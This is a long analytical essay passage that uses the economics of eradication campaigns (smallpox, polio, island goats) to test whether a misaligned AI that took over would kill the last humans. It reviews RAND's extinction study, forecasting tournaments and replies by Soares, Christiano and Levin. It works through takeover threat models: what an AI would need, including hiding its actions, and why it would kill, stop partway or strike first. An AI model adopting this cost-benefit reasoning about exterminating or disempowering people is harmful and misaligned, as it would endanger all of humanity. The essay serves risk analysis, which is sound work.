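Economists value a saving that recurs every year by using a discount rate, the percentage by which a dollar counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate *r*, a saving of $1 a year forever is worth $1/*r* today, which is about $33 at 3% and $20 at 5%. Barrett estimates the benefits of smallpox eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, which is worth $45 billion at 3%. He divides that by roughly $100 million of international funding and gets a ratio of about 450 to 1.

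That ratio is higher than it would be if it included what the affected countries spent themselves. Barrett counts only the international money as the extra cost of eradication over control, which is fair if those countries would have spent their share anyway. Miller and colleagues include the whole $298 million and get 159 to 1, which is still a very high return.

### Why a high level of control is a bad bargain

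In *Optimal Disease Eradication*, Barrett and Hoel (2007) work out the best policy over time for a disease that a vaccine can prevent. They find that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate maintained forever. Under special conditions, the best policy is either to eradicate or not to vaccinate at all.

A simpler model, from Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, shows why. Let *R*₀ be the number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. The disease dies out once the vaccinated share of the population, *p*, reaches a critical level *q* = 1 − 1/*R*₀. For polio *R*₀ is about 6, so *q* is about 83%. Below that level, an unvaccinated person's chance of infection is *R*₀(*q* − *p*). If a vaccination costs *v* and an infection costs *h*, the yearly cost per head of population is

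*vp* + *hR*₀(*q* − *p*)(1 − *p*).

The first term is the cost of vaccination, and the second is the cost of the infections that still happen.

If a vaccination costs $10 and an infection $5, the cheapest way to control the disease without eradicating it is to vaccinate 75% of people. This costs about $8.13 per person every year, including $7.50 for vaccination. Vaccinating 83% costs $8.33 per person, but only once, because it eradicates the disease. A government that vaccinated 82% of people indefinitely would pay almost that much every year because the disease would persist.

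In this example, eradication pays at any discount rate below about 97%, which is suspiciously high. The threshold is that high because Barrett assumes that the last person costs no more to vaccinate than the first, that the vaccine always works, and that one round of vaccination at the critical level eradicates the disease. He also assumes that eradication is permanent and costs nothing to maintain. If finishing cost 20 times as much, or $167 a head, eradication would pay only at discount rates below about 4.9%.

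One round would rarely be enough in practice. Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues (2013) point out in *Towards the endgame and beyond* that a disease takes twice as long to die out if each case causes an average of 0.75 new cases rather than 0.5. A campaign that only just pushes this average below one may therefore have to keep up its most expensive effort for years.

But Klepac and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that anyone could hold a disease just above zero for long. When a virus hardly circulates, the number of people who have neither caught it nor been vaccinated grows, and an outbreak can then be very large. Measles caused such outbreaks in Mongolia in 2001 and in Burkina Faso in 2009. Klepac and colleagues define the endgame of a campaign partly as the stage when the effort is too intense to maintain indefinitely.

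### A rule for finishing

We can allow for a steep last stretch by treating the finishing cost as a single sum, however unevenly it falls on the last few individuals. Let

- *F* be the finishing cost,
- *H* be the yearly holding cost, including any damage the remnant does,
- *W* be the yearly cost, after success, of watching for new arrivals and clearing them again,
- *r* be the discount rate.

Holding the remnant for ever costs *H*/*r* in today's money. Finishing costs *F* now and *W*/*r* for the watching that follows. Finishing is therefore cheaper if

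*F* < (*H* − *W*)/*r*.

The cost of removing the last individual matters to the decision to finish only as part of *F*, and its ratio to the cost of removing the first is irrelevant. Money already spent is also irrelevant because, as Barrett points out about polio, no decision taken today can recover it.

On Santiago, removing the last 1,000 goats and confirming that none were left cost $2.47 million. At a discount rate of 5%, that was worth paying if it saved about $123,000 a year. At 1%, about $25,000 a year would have been enough.

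We can roughly estimate what it would have cost to hold the herd at 1,000 goats. Suppose the herd would have grown by 30% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Hunters would then have had to remove 300 goats a year. The cost formula fitted earlier to the Santiago totals gives about $300 a goat at that density, or $90,000 a year.

Holding the herd at 100 goats would have meant removing only 30 a year, but at about $2,660 each, this would have cost about $80,000 a year. Holding it at ten would still have cost about $79,000. The annual cost hardly falls as the herd shrinks, because each goat takes much longer to remove from a small herd, and it drops sharply only when the last goat is gone.

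If watching and re-clearing cost $10,000 a year, finishing the eradication would have saved about $80,000 a year, enough to justify the expense at discount rates below about 3.2%. This calculation leaves out the damage done by the goats, which was the reason for the campaign. Even at a 5% discount rate, finishing was worthwhile for anyone who valued the plants that 1,000 goats would eat at $43,000 a year or more.

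The rule so far assumes that eradication will succeed. But an attempt may fail and leave the manager still paying to control the survivors, so the greater that risk, the larger the saving has to be. The table shows the yearly saving that would justify spending $2.47 million at the two success rates from the earlier discussion of failed island campaigns.

| Discount rate | Success certain | 85% chance of success | One-in-three chance |
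|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $123,000 | $145,000 | $370,000 |
| 3% | $74,000 | $87,000 | $222,000 |
| 1% | $25,000 | $29,000 | $74,000 |

### Patience, cheap holding and delay

A patient decision-maker, who has a low discount rate, has more reason to finish an eradication, because the cost comes once and the savings last for ever. Somebody who discounted at 1% could have justified spending five times as much on the last stretch on Santiago as somebody who discounted at 5%. An AI that expected to last for millions of years and cared about all of that time might discount at far less than 1%.

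Finishing is harder to justify, however, when holding the remnant is cheap. If finishing saved only $1,000 a year, spending $2.47 million on it would be worthwhile only at discount rates below 0.04%. If holding the remnant cost no more than watching an empty island, finishing would not pay at any discount rate. So even for a patient AI, we can't tell whether finishing would pay without knowing what survivors would cost it each year.

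It may also pay to finish later. Waiting a year costs *H* − *W*, and saves a year's interest on the finishing cost, *rF*. If the finishing cost does not change, this gives the same rule as before. But if it is falling by a fraction *f* each year, finishing now is better than finishing next year only if

*H* − *W* > (*r* + *f*)*F*.

At a 5% discount rate, the annual saving needed to justify finishing on Santiago now rather than later rises from $123,000 to $370,000 if the finishing cost falls by 10% a year. Costs did fall between the Santiago and Isabela campaigns, but by less than the per-hectare figures suggest.

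This weakens the argument from eradication. An AI whose abilities were improving quickly might leave the last survivors alone because killing them would soon take less effort. It would then only be postponing the killing, so its decision to stop would provide little assurance about what it would do later.

### When the dividend is late or never comes

By 2007, the high cost of each remaining polio case had led some people to suggest controlling the disease instead of eradicating it. *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007) tested that suggestion with a model based on the parts of India where polio persisted. It found that eradication would cost much less in the end than controlling polio forever, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Eradicating polio better option than control* (2007). But *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* notes that this finding depended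 on eradication being feasible in a reasonable time.

That condition matters a lot when the rule is applied to polio. Barrett (2004) cites an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year once polio vaccination stopped. Surveillance cost roughly $125 million a year at about that time, according to *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*. If surveillance had to continue, the net saving would be $1.375 billion a year, worth about $46 billion at a 3% discount rate. That would have justified spending heavily to finish eradication.

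The campaign then expected to stop polio by about 2005. A dividend that begins 25 years late is worth only about $22 billion at a 3% discount rate, and about $8 billion at 5%. Donors and governments have spent around $17 billion, though they would have spent much of that on controlling polio anyway.

Published forecasts have also become less favourable. In 1996, Bart, Foulds and Patriarca calculated that polio eradication would break even by 2007 (reported in Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi, 2015, *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication*). Forecasts from the following decade estimated a net benefit of $40–50 billion for 2010 to 2029, but a 2015 analysis estimated about $16 billion for 2013 to 2052. The two estimates cover different periods and use different years' dollars, so we should not read the whole gap as a loss.

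Ending wild cases might also fail to produce the dividend. Miller and colleagues found it hard to foresee a future without polio vaccination, because the virus in the live vaccine can itself cause outbreaks. If countries had to keep vaccinating, *W* would be nearly as large as *H* and most of the saving would disappear. Barrett returned to this problem in *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* (2013). Countries can collect the dividend only by stopping vaccination, which exposes them to the risk that the disease will return. He concluded that eradication is a seductive goal but very dangerous to pursue.

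Smallpox still costs money even though it has been eradicated. Some governments stockpile vaccine against a possible terrorist attack, and laboratories have to keep any remaining virus secure. These costs are small compared with the benefits of eradication, so they hardly affect the decision whether to finish it.

Malaria is the clearest case in which finishing may not save money. Sicuri and colleagues describe a study in which Sabot and others examined eight places that might eliminate the disease locally. The chance that elimination would cost less than control ranged from zero to 42%. Elimination could still be worth doing for people's health, but it would probably not pay for itself. One likely reason is that a country with malarial neighbours has to keep guarding against the disease after its last case.

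Governments can also stop an eradication campaign even when finishing it would be worth the cost. In one case in Barrett's 2003 model, eradication benefits the world as a whole, but the last country with the disease may rationally refuse to finish because it would bear the cost and receive only a fraction of the gain. Smallpox eradication was a bargain for nearly everyone, yet during its first seven years all donors together contributed less than $200,000 a year in cash. A single AI in control of everything would not face this problem, so a human campaign running out of money doesn't show that one decision-maker with the same costs would have stopped.

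### How anyone knows that none are left

No number of empty searches can prove that nothing is left. Each one only makes survivors less likely. Suppose the chance that some remain is *P*, and a search would find them with probability *d* if they were there. After *k* empty searches, Bayes' rule gives the new chance as

*P*(1 − *d*)^*k* / [*P*(1 − *d*)^*k* + 1 − *P*].

The numerator is the chance that survivors exist and every search missed them. The denominator adds the chance that there were none to find.

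Suppose an island has a 50% chance of having survivors, and each search would find any survivors half the time. That chance falls to about 33% after one empty search, 20% after two, 11% after three, and less than 1% after seven.

The answer depends heavily on *d*, which the searchers may not know. If each search has only a 10% chance of finding any survivors that exist, seven empty searches leave a 32% chance that some remain. The formula also assumes that the searches are independent. Seven searches by the same method may all miss an animal that has learned to avoid it, and so provide little more evidence than one. Polio went unnoticed in Sudan, which suggests that health officials there had overestimated *d*.

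*Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* avoids part of this difficulty. It uses the pattern of past sightings to estimate the chance that a species is still present, so managers do not need separate estimates of how easy the species is to detect and how long it persists.

### When to stop looking

Managers often declare success once the chance of survivors falls below 5% or 1%. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues call such thresholds arbitrary, because the acceptable chance depends on what it would cost to declare success too early. They instead choose how many surveys in a row must find nothing by working out which number gives the lowest total expected cost.

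*Invasive species eradication* (2023) explains that stopping a campaign too soon lets the survivors spread and do damage, and continuing too long wastes money on searching an empty place. Regan and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb for deciding when to stop came close to the exact solution. They applied their method to a campaign against the weed *Helenium amarum* and found that its managers had been cautious about when to stop.

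The basic trade-off fits in one line. Let *S* be the cost of another search and *E* the extra cost of declaring success wrongly instead of finding the survivors now. Another search is worth making as long as

*P* × *d* × *E* > *S*.

The left side is the chance that survivors exist and the search finds them, multiplied by what finding them saves.

Suppose each search costs $50,000 and has a 50% chance of finding survivors if there are any, and a false declaration would cost $5 million. The manager should search until the chance of survivors falls below 2%. Starting from even odds, that takes six empty searches, which cost $300,000. If a false declaration would cost only $500,000, two searches are enough, and if it would cost $50 million, the manager needs nine. A false declaration costs 100 times as much in the last case as in the one before, but searching costs less than five times as much,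 because each empty search halves the odds that anything is left.

On Santiago, the final monitoring cost $467,064. In the worst case, a missed pair of goats could have repopulated the island and forced the park to repeat the $6.1 million campaign. The monitoring was worth its cost if it lowered the chance of that outcome by at least about eight percentage points.

Survivors that are hard to detect are a bigger problem than high stakes. If each search has only a 10% chance of finding them, and still costs $50,000 with $5 million at risk, the manager should make 21 searches instead of six, at a total cost of $1.05 million. The chance that some survive is then still almost 10%, compared with 1.5% in the easier case, but another search would be too unlikely to find them to justify its cost.

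## Whether these costs carry over to humans and to an AI

Premise 2 is that the last humans, like the last goats on Santiago, would cost the most to remove. This is probably true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. In the formula fitted to the Santiago campaign, *c(n)* = *a* + *b/n*, anything that makes survivors harder to find raises *b*, which makes the last removals more expensive relative to the first. Cheaper labour lowers *a* and *b* by the same proportion, so even the last removal becomes cheaper, although the ratio of its cost to that of the first stays the same.

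### Why people would cost more than goats

Humans live in a wider range of environments than any animal that conservation teams have cleared from an island. ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of what could kill everyone, *Extinction of the human species*, counts this range among humanity's main advantages. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody in all those environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

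Goats learned to hide from hunters, but people can also warn strangers on the other side of the world and refuse to cooperate. Polio teams have struggled for years in places where parents distrust them, even though the teams are offering to protect those parents' children. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them would resist far more, so this part of the cost would probably be higher than in the disease campaigns.

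A common threat does not guarantee a united response, however. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. Participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and many thought current capabilities would be inadequate. The exercise covered the start of a crisis, so it bears more on whether people could prevent a takeover than on how much effort an AI would need to eliminate scattered survivors afterwards.

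People also depend on one another more than goats do. Two goats can restock an island, but Vermeer suggests that humanity would need a few thousand survivors to recover eventually. If smaller groups usually died out on their own, an AI might not have to hunt down the last survivors. In goat eradication, the last animals are the most expensive to remove. By the Santiago formula, the last 50 goats accounted for about $1.2 million of the $2.0 million that the team spent on the last 1,000. But nobody knows how many survivors humanity would need, and the number may be well below a few thousand. The people of Pitcairn Island in the Pacific, for example, descend largely from fewer than 30 settlers who arrived in 1790.

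### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most direct study of the question is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the RAND scientist Vermeer and two co-authors. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then asked whether an AI could use each of three dangers commonly regarded as existential to kill everyone, but not whether it would try.

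The team expected to confirm the hypothesis but could not. It concluded that causing extinction would be immensely challenging for an AI, but that nobody could rule it out. It also concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

Vermeer points out that a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. In the Santiago formula, each halving of a population takes about the same amount of searching. Going from 8.2 billion people to 820,000 takes about 13 halvings, and going from there to a single person takes nearly 20 more. By that crude measure, such a disaster would bring humanity only 40% of the way to extinction. This is the best numerical case for premise 2.

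The study also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse. The team thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

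An AI that had already taken over would meet most of these conditions. It would control the physical systems, and it would no longer need to hide. If it could also run its own industry, only the objective would be missing. RAND's findings therefore apply best to an AI that is still trying to gain power, while the argument from eradication is about one that already has it.

### What the forecasters argued

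The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, in 2022. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

Several teams gave much the same reason as RAND for low numbers. One pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the rest of civilisation, number perhaps ten thousand. Another compared remote communities to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it. The first point is about cost and supports premise 2. The raccoon comparison supports premise 3 because it is about motive, and it would hold even if killing remote people took no effort.

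At least among the superforecasters, estimates of extinction risk were also low partly because they covered only the period to 2100. One team of forecasters stressed how hard it would be to kill some eight billion people in 78 years or less. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' median barely differed between the two dates, at 6% and 7%.

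A later project by the tournament's organisers paired people worried about AI with sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports each group's median forecast that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within the next thousand years. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. These figures combine such different outcomes that we can't infer much about extinction from them. But they suggest that many sceptics doubted the speed and completeness of the harm more than the harm itself.

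The forecasts are also old, last updated in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to advances in AI that later happened, compared with 24.6% from experts. Both groups underestimated the technology, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, did so by more. This is a reason to discount their view of what an AI could manage, but it doesn't weaken the raccoon argument.

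### Taking power first

In its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to the three dangers in the study. The criticism is fair, because examining three routes can show that extinction is possible but cannot rule out an easier one.

The Observatory's main objection was that conquerors seldom take power by killing everyone. It cited the Netherlands, which surrendered to Germany in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population. That figure leaves out deaths in the earlier fighting, but including them would not change the point. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

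One reader objected that this unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately asked only about extinction. The reply was that loss of control would probably be permanent, so the AI would have billions of years to carry out any plan. The reader was right about what RAND had set out to study. But people who cite the study as evidence that humanity would survive a takeover need it to cover what happens afterwards, and the Observatory's argument is stronger on that point.

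The Observatory did not explain why an AI would use the time to kill everyone. It wrote that extinction could follow "if desired", and RAND had set aside the question of desire from the start. Having no deadline makes killing everyone easier, but the AI would also never have to begin. After taking the Netherlands with relatively few deaths, the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 of its Jews and left most other people alive. Control made the killing possible, but ideology determined whom they killed. An AI in control would likewise need a reason to kill everyone who remained.

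### Labour, budgets and slow breeding

Eradication campaigns led by humans run short of money even though they use only a tiny share of world output. The polio programme's yearly budget, for example, is less than a thousandth of 1% of world output, which exceeds $100 trillion. An AI that controlled the economy would not depend on donors or budget votes for funding.

A misaligned AI would still have other uses for its labour. Soon after a takeover, when it might have few machines and much to build, even a modest effort to eliminate humanity could delay something it cared about more. That effort would matter less as its industry grew. If several AI systems shared power, each might leave the others to supply the resources, as governments did with smallpox eradication. The phrase "an AI with no budget vote" applies only if there is a single decision-maker, and a takeover might not produce one.

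The other large difference is that humans reproduce slowly. A herd of 1,000 goats that grows by 30% a year reaches about 3,700 in five years, so an eradication team that takes a long break loses most of its progress. At 2% a year, which is fast for humans, 1,000 people become 1,104 in the same time. Even without setbacks, 5,000 survivors would take about 720 years to become eight billion again at that rate. An AI could therefore pause for decades without losing much ground, which makes finishing easier.

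But slow growth also makes it cheaper to stop short of eradication. Suppose the goats on Santiago had bred at 2% a year instead of 30%. Holding the herd at 1,000 would have meant removing 20 goats a year, at a cost of about $6,000 instead of $90,000. That is less than the $10,000 a year assumed earlier for watching an empty island, so killing the last goats would never have saved the park any money on hunting. Only the damage the goats did could have justified it. Human numbers would also grow slowly, so the case for killing the last survivors would have to rest on the harm they could do.

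### Extinctions without a campaign

A more basic problem with using eradication campaigns to predict human extinction is that most species humans have driven extinct died out without anyone intending it.

The ecologists Kristen Saban and John Wiens studied 912 plant and animal species that went extinct in the past 500 years (summarised in Stolte 2025, *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*). Most of the species lived only on isolated islands, where the most common cause of extinction was invasive species, including the rats, pigs and goats that people had brought. On continents, the main cause was habitat loss.

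Hawaii alone accounts for almost a quarter of the island losses, according to Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025). Some of the causes there were very indirect. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* describes how foraging pigs altered the habitat, which allowed invasive mosquitoes to spread and infect native birds with malaria and pox. Nobody was paying to find the last bird of each species, so nobody had a reason to stop when birds became more expensive to find.

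People did kill many animals deliberately. *Insular threat associations within taxa worldwide* counts the links between extinct island species and the threats they faced. For land vertebrates, invasive species made up 43.6% of the links, exploitation of wildlife 34.5% and cultivation 11.6%. But people who hunt for food usually want the meat and don't care whether the species disappears. As one kind of prey becomes rare, they can live on another and still kill the rare animal when they happen to meet it. Because they are already out searching for the common prey, *b* in the formula is close to zero for the rare species, and the cost of the last kill hardly rises.

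This may be how many of the largest land animals disappeared. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing a tonne or more survived the last 50,000 years or so. Researchers have long argued over whether climate or people caused the losses. The paper finds little support for climate and concludes that people killed these animals faster than they could reproduce. It rejects a rapid "blitzkrieg" because people and the animals often overlapped for millennia. Sites in South America where people killed large animals span about 10,000 years.

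A small excess of deaths over births is enough to drive a species extinct if it lasts. Suppose a species can grow by at most 5% a year and hunters take 6%. At a net loss of about 1% a year, a population of 100,000 falls below ten in a little over 900 years. No generation of hunters has to make a special effort, and few hunters would live to see a noticeable change.

Even the large animal species that survived could lose nearly all their members. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used genetic data to reconstruct the past numbers of 139 living species and found that 91% had declined. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years, and links the fall to the spread of humans.

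Governments have occasionally tried to eliminate a species, and ending the campaign does not always save it. From 1888 to 1909, Tasmania paid bounties for killing thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for attacks on sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936, 27 years after the bounties ended.

### Which species survived people

*Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on an online forum, treats this history as evidence about AI, arguing that intelligent newcomers can wipe out the species they compete with. It cites two exceptions as grounds for hope. Africa's large animals evolved alongside humans and suffered far fewer extinctions, and dogs became our partners.

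Neither exception is very reassuring. Africa's animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to increasingly capable hunters, whereas humans will have had a few decades to adapt to AI. The Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survives through partnership with humans, but only as domestic cattle, whose owners decide where and how long they live.

The post is also wrong to describe the extinctions as sudden, since Svenning and colleagues found that many took millennia. A slow process is worse for the argument from eradication than a sudden one, because it means that continued pressure was enough to cause extinction without a determined effort.

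Humans have some traits that should help them survive, including large brains, which *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* links to survival. But the study also notes that animals with no experience of humans may have succumbed even to light hunting, and humans have no experience of an opponent more capable than themselves.

Humans breed slowly, which should make us easier to eliminate because a slow-breeding species can replace fewer losses. The evidence for this is mixed. Svenning and colleagues cite models in which slow breeding explains why large animals died out and small ones survived. But *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul’s megafauna* found that slow breeding could not account for the order in which species disappeared from Sahul, the landmass that once joined Australia and New Guinea.

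RAND's hypothesis relied most on humans being dispersed and adaptable, but the extinction record is mixed on how well those traits protect a species. Most species lost in the past 500 years lived in small areas, which suggests that a wide range is good protection. But some species that died out earlier had enormous ranges. Scimitar cats, for example, lived from Alaska to Texas and could eat many kinds of prey.

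The 912 extinct species in Saban and Wiens's data are also fewer than one in 2,000 of the species it covers. The count is a minimum, since conservation scientists have formally assessed only about 7.5% of known plants and animals. Still, most species have survived 500 years of human expansion without anyone trying to save them. Human industry has left a great deal of land and sea habitable, but an AI's industry might leave much less. Even for wildlife, Wiens warns against projecting past extinctions into the future, because the causes are changing. His study also found that past losses are a poor guide to which groups are at risk now.

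## What an AI would gain by killing more people, and where the gain runs out

Most of the species that people drove extinct had not threatened humans. Humanity could threaten a misaligned AI, at least for a while. An AI acting for instrumental reasons would kill people mainly to remove that threat. It might also want the energy and materials that people use, but it could take those without setting out to kill anyone.

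### The fear of a second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says people would threaten an AI by building a rival superintelligence. He thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to make all its infrastructure robust against any rival they built.

One reader replied that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next generation of AI, so it would worry mostly about whether its own successors shared its goals. A human-built rival would matter only until the first AI had pulled far ahead. Another reader pointed out that the AI could have both problems at once. Even so, the human-built rival would become less of a problem with time, unless AI progress levels off soon after superintelligence arrives and latecomers can catch up.

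Building a rival also takes advanced industry. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about technology for Understanding AI, discuss how much AI depends on human labour. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the workers carry so much of the knowledge in their heads.

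In Lee's example nearly everyone is still alive, but nobody can make advanced chips. An AI that feared only a rival would then gain little by killing more people. Another of Soares's readers made the same point, doubting that eight billion cavemen could build a superintelligence any time soon. The reader added that most people depend on global supply chains to survive, so the loss of industry might be just as bad for them.

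Suppose an intact civilisation had a 10% chance of building a rival that defeated the AI, and survivors without industry had a 0.001% chance. Destroying industry would then remove 99.99% of the risk, however many people survived, and killing all the survivors would remove only the remaining 0.01%.

Even without a chip factory, a small group with a working data centre and a copy of an advanced model might be dangerous. But the danger would fade as the hardware wore out, which would take a few years according to *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on Substack.

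Survivors could also rebuild, but human populations grow so slowly that the AI would probably have centuries to notice. It could wait until they began to recover industry and then decide what to do. So even if premise 3 holds for a small, poor group today, an AI might not leave it alone forever.

### Partial harm as a stopping point

*Extinction Attacks* argues that an AI that attacked humanity would aim to leave people permanently unable to challenge it, rather than seek extinction for its own sake. The essay compares two published scenarios. In one, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI kills almost everyone and then the survivors. In the other, by Josh Clymer, 3% of humanity, or nearly 250 million people, survives without any power. The essay considers the two outcomes virtually identical from the AI's point of view.

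The AI might reach that position with far fewer deaths, because the outcome depends on how fast each side grows afterwards. Suppose humanity is still 10% stronger than the AI when the killing stops, but the AI's power doubles every year while humanity's grows by 3%. The AI would catch up in less than two months and be almost 700 times stronger after ten years. Even a tenfold human lead would last only about three and a half years.

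This reasoning suggests that an AI would stop at partial harm, but it treats power as a single quantity. Three and a half years is plenty of time to switch off an AI if people know where it runs and can agree to act. People can recover as long as they can use the advantages they still have, so the AI might have to do much more damage to prevent that than the growth rates suggest.

In a 2026 response to Redwood Research's essay, Levin doubts that an AI would stop partway. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, which leaves 8% for everything in between. These figures include futures with no takeover. If an AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Redwood Research's 50%.

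Levin thinks that only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill around half of humanity. He compares this to airliner accidents. Among those with at least one death, roughly half kill everyone on board, and very few kill about half the passengers. The analogy is weak because, unlike a crashing aircraft, an AI that wanted only to end resistance could stop once it had done enough damage.

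He argues more convincingly that hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. An AI that meant to stop at partial harm might therefore kill far more people than it intended. But even if 99% of humanity died, 82 million people would be left, and the AI would still have to decide whether to pursue them.

Levin also expects people to resist so desperately that the AI must either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. This is plausible while people can still do the AI serious damage. It is less convincing for scattered survivors without industry, who might go on resisting without endangering the AI. His arguments are a good reason to doubt that partial harm would be moderate, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen to the last few thousand people.

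Like Redwood Research, Levin accepts that an AI might act irrationally. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or malicious persona. A future system that failed similarly might keep killing even if this greatly harmed its own interests.

### When a tiny remaining risk is worth removing

A rational AI might also keep going, because the survivors could threaten everything it values. Let *V* be the value of all that the AI expects to have, *p* the chance that the survivors will one day cost it all of that, and *F* the finishing cost in the same units. If killing them removed the risk and created no new one, it would pay when

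*pV* > *F*.

If finishing took resources worth a millionth of *V*, any risk above one in a million would justify it. An AI that expected to use the resources of many stars might value those needed for a campaign on one planet at far less than a millionth of *V*. The threat from a few thousand farmers could then be extremely small and still be worth removing. This is a serious problem for the argument from eradication, because premise 3 is only that the threat is small, and the resources needed to remove it may matter even less to the AI.

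Figures in Christiano's reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* seem to support the opposite conclusion. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity much lower than one in a billion. After such precautions, killing everyone could gain the AI at most a billionth of *V*, so it would be worthwhile only if the AI had to give up less than that to do it.

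A billionth of today's world economy is about $100,000 a year, which would not buy much. In an economy a billion times larger, a billionth would equal everything the world now produces. The resources needed to kill the last survivors depend mostly on conditions on Earth, so they become a smaller share of the AI's total as it expands elsewhere. We therefore can't tell from Christiano's figures whether the AI would gain more than it spent by killing them. He uses the figures instead to argue that the resources involved are so small that even a slight preference for people to live or die would outweigh them.

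The calculation so far assumes that killing the survivors is safe for the AI. If the attempt created a new risk *q* of losing everything, perhaps by turning human allies or another AI against it, the condition would become

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *F*.

If *q* is at least as large as *p*, the AI gains nothing by killing the survivors, however much is at stake, because *V* multiplies both risks. If people posed a one-in-a-billion threat, the AI would have to be sure that its campaign carried an even smaller risk. But it would also need extraordinary confidence to put *p* that low, since people might think of something it had overlooked. When the stake is very large, the decision depends on tiny probabilities that even a superintelligence might struggle to estimate, so we cannot infer from the stake alone that the AI would kill the survivors.

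### Why a weaker AI might kill more people

Under the same formula, the gain depends on how strong the AI is relative to humanity. An AI that sees a 10% chance of being defeated by humanity would gain 100 million times as much from removing the threat, relative to its stake, as one that sees a one-in-a-billion chance.

Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%, and thought weak AI systems were one of the main reasons. A weak system might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats. It might also be unable to make people harmless without killing them.

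Redwood Research also expects more deaths if the AI is weaker, but its rough estimates suggest that killing during a takeover would usually leave survivors. Leaving aside futures in which industrial expansion causes extinction, it expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average and gives a 5% chance that it causes extinction.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses a simple game to study the period when people can still shut the AI down. People choose whether to trust the AI or strike first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI expects to do at least as well by confronting people as by staying peaceful, the only equilibrium is conflict, even though it badly harms both sides. An AI that expects an imminent attack has more reason to fight. The game has only one AI and one human authority and treats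 the AI's incentive as fixed, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such a conflict is. After a takeover, a first strike by people would have little effect, so the AI would largely lose this reason for killing them.

A rival AI could restore the incentive to kill more people. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI that controlled everything would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days for people's sake, but if it had an evenly matched rival, the same delay might lose it the war and most of what it hoped to gain. An AI in that position might seize resources that people needed to live, or kill people who got in its way, even if they posed no threat.

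Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Another reader thought that several AI systems might agree to divide everything and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Either outcome would remove the urgency of war without giving an AI any reason to protect people.

Rivalry might even help people in some cases. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It compares four situations, each worse for people than the last. In the first, people can still punish a superintelligence. In the second, they cannot, but it has to compete with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in people's future.

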